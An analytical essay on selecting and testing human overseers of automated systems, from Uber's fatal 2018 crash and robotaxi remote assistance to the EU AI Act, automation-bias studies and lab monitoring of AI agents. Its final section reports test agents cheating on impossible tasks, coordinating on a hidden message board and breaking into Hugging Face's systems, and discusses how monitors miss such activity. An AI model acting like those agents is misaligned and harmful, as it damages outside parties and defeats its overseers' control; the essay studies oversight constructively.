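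If the final version keeps these roles, companies will largely judge the competence of their own monitors, and they will have the same conflict of interest as a ship's captain who is short of qualified officers. FAA inspectors could check the companies' judgement by staging a lost radio link or an approaching aircraft in a simulator and recording how many coordinators notice and respond in time.

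## Choosing people to supervise AI systems in use

The flight coordinators in the FAA's drone proposal would supervise aircraft that mostly fly themselves. Uber gave people a similar job in its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, with its operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

### An operator who had passed her tests

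The operator's job was to watch the road and the car's behaviour, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified the pedestrian at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard unless braking could prevent the crash, so hard braking was left to the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

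According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. This operator was licensed and had at least three weeks of training, including a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. She had passed a written test and a driving test, and had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB ruled out her licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. Her tests had shown that she could respond to a pedestrian when she was looking, but not that she would keep looking through a night shift in a self-driving car. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

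Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. That person had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she picked up a phone.

Her managers were unlikely to notice either. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration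 and initiative, none of which measures how well a person watches the road.

### Replacing operators with mission specialists

In July 2018, Uber dismissed about 100 operators, most of them in Pittsburgh. It planned to replace them with about 55 "mission specialists", according to METRO Magazine's *Uber terminates 100 self-driving car operators in Pittsburgh* (2018). Uber told StateScoop that the new job required technically trained people who were comfortable driving on roads and a test track. SiliconANGLE's *Uber self-driving cars return to the road* (2018) reports that the specialists began by driving the cars themselves. In December, Uber resumed self-driving tests with one specialist behind the wheel and another in the passenger seat.

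There seems to be no evidence that the new staff were better monitors than the old. Like the old course, the new one lasted at least three weeks, but it put more emphasis on distraction, emergency manoeuvres and communication between the two specialists. Some specialists were former operators who had taken at least 30 hours of extra training. The NTSB concluded that the second person and a new camera system began to address the lack of supervision, but this was a judgement about the arrangements, not a measurement of what specialists noticed.

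Uber also changed the working and test conditions. The new camera sounded a chime when the specialist looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Specialists could spend at most four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, whereas operators had been allowed to drive for ten. Uber confined the tests to a one-mile loop and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, which reduces a car's braking distance by more than two-thirds. A good safety record under these conditions would be weak evidence of the staff's competence.

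Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death no matter who was in the driver's seat. Uber had switched it off during self-driving tests because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the radar problem and left Volvo's braking on.

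Uber could have used its own recordings to test whether the new staff paid more attention, by comparing how often operators looked away before the crash with how often specialists did so afterwards on similar roads. Switching off the chime for some specialists would have shown how much of any improvement came from the chime.

### Helping robotaxis from a distance

By 2026, several American companies were running cars or lorries with nobody in the driver's seat. Staff in an office provide *remote assistance* when a vehicle encounters something its software cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure. They usually answer a question or suggest a path, and the software determines how the vehicle responds.

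In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies who did this work. The table compares three that answered in some detail.

| Company | Where staff work | Driving licence | Typical shift | Can staff move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | 12 hours | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | 7.5 hours at the desk | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
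| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Local | 9 hours | Only a stopped car, at 2 mph, to get it off a fast road |

Aurora (2026) told Markey that it had retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers for the work. Tesla prefers people with experience of ride-hailing or similar work. Waymo described two tiers of agents in its reply. Ordinary agents answer the kinds of question they have passed a certification test for, and a senior Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, the police and other complicated events. All agents requalify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to live work.

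About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents are in the Philippines. They need a Philippine licence, a clean driving record and good English, and they learn the local American road rules. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, and Congressman Buddy Carter, a Republican, raised concerns about staff abroad. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Markey's office found that no other company in the inquiry used overseas staff, and argued that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American test.

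Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents wait in a pool, and the software assigns them questions from whichever car needs help, so they do not each watch 43 cars. Waymo treats its actual ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential.

This arrangement spares people from hours of watching for something rare, but it relies on the car to detect the problem. Uber's car misidentified a pedestrian and predicted the wrong path for her. A robotaxi that made the same mistake might not trigger a request for help.

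None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff help their vehicles, and Waymo's staffing figures allow a wide range. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars complete more than 400,000 paid trips, or about 34 for each hour an agent works. If an agent can answer one question a minute, Waymo could be answering anywhere from almost none to almost two questions per trip. The frequency matters because even a small error rate can produce many wrong answers. If a fleet asked 10,000 questions a day and agents answered 99 per cent correctly, 100 answers a day would be wrong.

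### A wrong answer about a school bus

In one publicly reported case, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote agent to say whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. The NTSB reports that six vehicles in total passed the bus and that nobody crashed. Texas officials counted at least 19 times that school year when Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses, and the company had recalled its vehicles in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

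The car had correctly stopped, but it then followed dangerous advice from a human helper and broke the law. The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would reject such advice.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so this case does not support the argument against overseas staff. Distance also adds little delay. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and Waymo's American centres and about 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad, while an agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply. It is unclear from the public account whether the agent misread the picture, had a poor view of the bus or answered too hastily. Waymo judges its agents partly on how long they take, which could encourage haste, much as counting bags per hour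 can encourage an airport screener to stop looking.

Waymo could test whether an agent's location or licence matters. It already trains agents with recordings of real events, and it could mix recorded scenes with known answers into their normal questions, without connecting them to a moving car. It could then compare the hit rates and false-alarm rates of agents in Michigan and the Philippines. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against an industry code of practice, but the audit examined training and procedures rather than publishing how often agents are right.

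The office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance, though California has training requirements that the robotaxi company Zoox says it follows. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported his call for federal rules on 31 March. His office said he would introduce a bill to set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and connection delays, and to require companies to report on their operations.

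### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or forms a safety component of a machine. It requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on it.

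Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. A bank would fail the authority requirement if it let a junior clerk review automated loan refusals but not reverse them. It would fail the competence requirement if it gave the job to a director who did not understand the system.

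For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also bars an organisation from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply to some of the most important uses.

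Requiring a second reviewer to agree reduces false matches but also loses some correct ones. Suppose each reviewer confirms 90 per cent of correct matches and 10 per cent of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they will confirm 81 per cent of correct matches and 1 per cent of false ones. In practice their mistakes will often coincide, because two strangers who look alike to one reviewer will probably look alike to the other. The share of false matches they both confirm will then be between 1 and 10 per cent.

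The Act does not require overseers to hold a particular rank, degree or licence, to catch a minimum share of errors, or to be tested with planted errors. An organisation may therefore choose a senior professional, a trained clerk or a specialist reviewer, and must decide for itself what competence is necessary. This flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices, but an organisation could easily mistake a training certificate for evidence that its staff can catch errors.

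These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

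### Experts and novices given wrong advice

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether a more expert overseer catches more of a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

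| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the machine was right would find almost no difference between the most and least experienced. When the machine was wrong, the most experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of these cases wrong. Only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

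Expertise can also make people more suspicious of a machine without making them better at catching its errors. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave advice on chest X-rays to 265 doctors, some of them radiologists and the rest internal or emergency medicine doctors with less experience of such images. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from a machine. But wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other doctors less accurate, regardless of which source they were told it came from.

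*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who got advice without the errors. The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped, since the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

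These results favour assigning oversight to people who know the subject well, but they do not support relying on seniority or a course in AI. An organisation comparing two tiers should include some convincing but wrong advice in the test and count how often each tier overrides correct advice.

### Losing the skill that oversight needs

Even a well-chosen expert may lose their expertise over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that people keep their judgement through practice, and that AI systems are taking over the work that provided this practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing machine-drafted contracts instead of drafting them may become worse at noticing a missing clause. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators in 1983. The 2026 article cites experiments on overreliance, including flight-simulator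 studies in which the error rate was about 55 per cent even though pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. These experiments show that people check too little, not that they have lost the ability to check.

Working with AI may make people worse at doing the same task without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to find growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the system, some before its introduction and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study,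 so experience does not seem to have protected them.

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or a heavier workload may have left doctors less time for each patient. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the machine to mark a growth. Researchers could test these explanations by telling doctors to search recorded examinations carefully without the machine. If the doctors still missed growths they would once have found, they would probably have lost skill. If they found them, the problem would be habit, which a reminder or a change of routine might correct.

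The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. A specialist who only reviews a machine's work gets no such practice unless the employer provides it, but a doctor who handles some cases without AI gets it as part of the job. The employer must accept slower work on those cases, and perhaps worse results if the machine is better than the doctor.

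### The case against relying on human oversight

Some critics think that choosing better overseers does not address the main problem. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on government use of algorithms and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies can make matters worse, because a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails.

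Overseers can also add errors, as the agent in Novi did. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the machine, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the machine was better.

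This problem grows as machines improve. The World Economic Forum cites a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 per cent and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94. An expert who replaced the model's answer whenever the two disagreed would bring the score down to about 65. To raise the score, the expert has to recognise the disagreements in which the model is more likely to be wrong. Human oversight can still be worthwhile if the person has information the machine lacks, such as a patient's account of their pain.

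Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things an overseer might achieve, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A company that needs only the first might do better to build a system that stops safely by itself. For example, a robotaxi that has lost its connection can pull over without help, and Volvo's brakes did not depend on anyone watching the road. A hospital may expect the third, but the pairs in the average experiment in Vaccaro's collection did not achieve it.

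Green would require a government agency to show that people can provide human oversight before the agency relies on it. Waymo could show this for questions about school buses, because someone can check from a recording whether the stop arms were out. It would be much harder for a court that uses software to predict which defendants will commit another crime. The court would have to wait months or years to learn whether a released defendant reoffended, and it can never observe what a defendant in jail would have done if released.

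## Overseeing AI agents at the laboratories that build them

Companies that develop the most advanced AI systems have to oversee them before anyone else uses them, often while some safeguards are switched off for testing. Much of this work involves *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier but let the tests continue.

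### Who watches the agents

Software does most of the monitoring. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that automated monitors examine agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to bypass security. Other tools look for unusual activity on the company's network. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour. Senior staff are less involved in the daily work. A Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from several departments assesses models and safeguards and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices.

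Before July, the monitors that read agents' reasoning had mostly covered employees' use of coding agents, not research. As a result, the network tools and the on-call staff seem to have been largely responsible for monitoring the July tests.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar mixture of monitoring. Its February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of coding agents after they have acted, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and informal monitoring by employees who use the models in their daily work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a new program that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Manheim and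 Homewood would call those later checks oversight rather than control, because they could find a break-in but not stop one.

Neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's August post gives the number of people who answer alerts, their qualifications, shift lengths or managers. Both also omit human reviewers' hit rates and false-alarm rates. Waymo gave Senator Markey more detail about the people who respond to requests from its cars. Anthropic says it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, but it doesn't say how many, if any, reviewed what agents did.

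### Warnings before the break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

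OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The table shows what OpenAI staff noticed before and after the attack.

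| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network and using a message board during the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator access to a shared software service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
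| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI, then Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The break-in began on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff had advised against stopping the test, and ended on 13 July. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. By then, Hugging Face had announced that AI agents were responsible for the break-in but did not know which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

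Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, but the company did detect the problem on 27 June. Responders also got much of the diagnosis right, since they traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board. They seem to have misjudged how dangerous the activity was. People expect agents in a hacking test to scan a network, so an experienced security engineer might easily have thought it harmless.

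The more senior staff knew less about the incident than the responders did. When OpenAI repaired the damage on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. If they alone had decided whether to restart the tests, they would have done so without knowing a fact that the responders had found nine days earlier.

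It is unclear from OpenAI's report who had the authority to stop the test in June, or whether anyone disagreed with the advice. The company has since promised to specify who may pause or end such activity. Staff who receive a serious alert can now end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the default was apparently to continue. The new rule resembles the one that lets a first officer take over after two unanswered calls. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

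OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what had happened, and staff had already received an alert in June. It would be more useful to know how often the monitors page people about harmless tests, since frequent false alarms may lead staff to dismiss alerts.

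METR did not check OpenAI's account of these decisions. The company's investigation and planned reforms were outside the scope the two had agreed on, so the public record of who noticed what comes from OpenAI itself.

### Thirty thousand flags a day

Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported running at once in September 2026. If each agent raises one flag a day and a person takes ten minutes to review each flag, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 eight-hour shifts without breaks.

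The laboratory could use another AI model to sort the flags. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 flags concern real problems, and the model passes on 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the others. People then receive about 327 flags a day, which they can review in seven shifts. But they never see three of the real problems, and 92 per cent of the flags they do see are false. Like an airport screener who has seen hundreds of harmless bags, they have good reason to expect the next flag to be false.

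Ten minutes is also too short to read the full record of what an agent did. The records METR studied were often many millions of tokens (pieces of words) long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer with ten minutes must rely on an extract or summary, usually one prepared by another AI model.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched old records for break-ins. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found some that its search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. At ten minutes each, reviewing them by hand would have taken people about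 1.5 million hours, or roughly 850 working years for one person.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, so they served as a small seeded test of the search. But a search that caught only half of all incidents would still have about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like before the search began, so the result is weak evidence that the search would find an unfamiliar one.

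Human review had already fallen behind elsewhere at Anthropic. The company trains its models on many simulated tasks, and automated monitors flag those that a model could complete by cheating. A person had to judge each flagged task, and by spring 2026 faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks and allowed those back only after repair. The freeze temporarily reduced the flow of work, much as the RAF had divided its radar traffic between several filter rooms.

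The pressure on reviewers will probably increase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the figure comes partly from informal polls. But even if the true figure were three, a reviewer who once checked one colleague's work would have three times as much to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, according to a retrospective analysis, automated code review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website. That would be a real help to human reviewers, but it would still have missed most of the bugs.

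### Changing who reviews the work

Replacing on-call staff with senior researchers might have helped on 27 June, if those researchers had understood the message board's importance. But there are far too few senior researchers to review hundreds of flags a day, and they may also lack the necessary knowledge, since promotion does not make one person an expert in every relevant field. OpenAI concluded that recognising such behaviour can require specialists in security, safety, model training and *alignment* (making a model behave as its developers intend).

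Even the most expert people available may be unable to judge the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined confidential data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Much of the data had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what it meant. If the company's own specialists disagree about what a model's behaviour means, passing the decision to a more senior reviewer will not necessarily improve it.

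Adding an expert to advise the people on call suits the June alert better. A security engineer could have explained what the agents had reached, and an alignment researcher might have explained why agents that were supposed to work separately should not be cooperating. OpenAI's new procedure is supposed to define which teams must take part in such decisions. That should help avoid the problem with the early shift technical advisors, whom crews often failed to consult. The advisor must also respond quickly. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling systems across several clusters in under 13 hours. An expert who answers within half an hour could intervene in an attack at that speed, but reading the records the next morning would be too late.

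Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Training the reviewers would address this problem, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. It could test whether the tighter criteria work by mixing tasks with known faults into the reviewers' normal queue.

Such training can quickly become outdated. A nuclear plant stays much the same for years, but a laboratory may train several new models in one year, and each may misbehave in ways its predecessors did not. Staff who learned to recognise the message board of July 2026 might not recognise the next method of cheating. They would need examples of each model's new misbehaviour, which somebody would first have to discover.

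A laboratory can also move the duty down to specialist reviewers or software. Stopping a test usually does little harm, since the laboratory can run it again, so even a junior reviewer could safely have that power. Anthropic's new monitor acts without waiting for anyone, which makes sense when an agent can do damage in seconds. But an automated monitor may share the faults of the model it watches, especially if the same company trained both. A human specialist avoids this problem but is much slower.

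None of these changes helps if the reviewer answers to the person whose work they review. Suppose a manager has promised to finish a training run by Friday, and a reviewer on the same team finds a suspicious flag on Thursday. Dismissing it keeps the run on schedule, and the harm from a mistake may not appear for months. A reviewer in a separate department has less reason to dismiss the flag but may not know enough about the experiment to interpret it. American nuclear plants faced the same problem when deciding whether shift technical advisors should report to the operations department.

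### Less expert supervisors with AI help

If no human is expert enough to judge an agent's work unaided, a laboratory can give the person overseeing the agent an AI assistant. To test this, researchers need cases where somebody already knows the right answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who later took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, proposed experiments in which non-experts supervise a more capable model and experts then check the result. If the non-experts do well, the same method may work on questions that nobody can check.

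Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Together, the people and the chatbot did better than either did alone, unlike the average pair in Vaccaro's collection of experiments. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories that the human judges had not read. The judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate.

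Later results are less reassuring about large differences in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues used AI models as both supervisors and supervised in four games. They estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a model 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. The supervisor would succeed in 52 per cent of debates, but in only 10 per cent of attempts to find deliberately hidden flaws in code, and in 9 and 14 per cent of the other two games. The supervisors were not people, and games have clearer rules than a laboratory's research, but the results suggest that a method that works for debates may be of little use for reviewing code.

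The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents worked on a safety research problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. In 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they closed 97 per cent of the gap between a poor result and the best one expected. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, though they had far fewer working hours. People could check the agents' result by looking at a score, even if they couldn't have found the solution themselves. Supervising agents is much harder when the research has no such score, as when an agent argues that a new model is safe.

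METR's work at OpenAI shows how AI agents can err when reviewing records outside an experiment. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and used agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 records. One agent left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so METR could not rule out that its agents had deliberately misled it, though it found no sign that they had.

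METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI. Nobody knows how many errors remain, because no experts read the same records by hand. Even a random sample of 20 records, at three million tokens each, would take about 3,000 hours to read. Experts could instead check a sample of the assistants' claims against the original text, though this would not show what the assistants had left out.

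### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members received company computers and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need to be expert in assessing advanced models and should not own shares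 in the company they evaluate.

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but they came from an earlier project. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said it was separate from the new arrangement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reports therefore show what outsiders can do with unusual access, but they are not results from the embedded team.

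The main argument for outsiders is that they can disagree with the company without risking a promotion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An employee could have reached the same conclusion, but the public might never have heard about it. Outsiders can also make a company examine its own records more carefully, as when Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing data for METR.

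Their independence has limits. METR accepts no payment for these assessments and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but companies give it access to their models. It used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. METR also depends on companies continuing to invite it. It acknowledged that concern about future invitations had affected how it handled drafting and redactions at OpenAI, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB, by contrast, can investigate an air crash without the airline's consent.

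A company may also withhold the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in its assessment of research speed. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This concern is reasonable because publishing a method for speeding up AI development could increase the risk that METR was studying. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, although METR was free to say that the redactions had been important.

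Six people cannot read the work of thousands of agents, and access to a company's records does not by itself include the power to stop a test. Embedded evaluators are better placed to find patterns over weeks than to answer an overnight alert. They could also test the people who answer alerts, for example by showing on-call staff, security engineers and alignment researchers the same recorded alerts, including the one from 27 June, mixed with harmless ones, and publishing each group's hit rate and false-alarm rate. A laboratory would have little reason to redact those figures, because they would not help a competitor build a better model.
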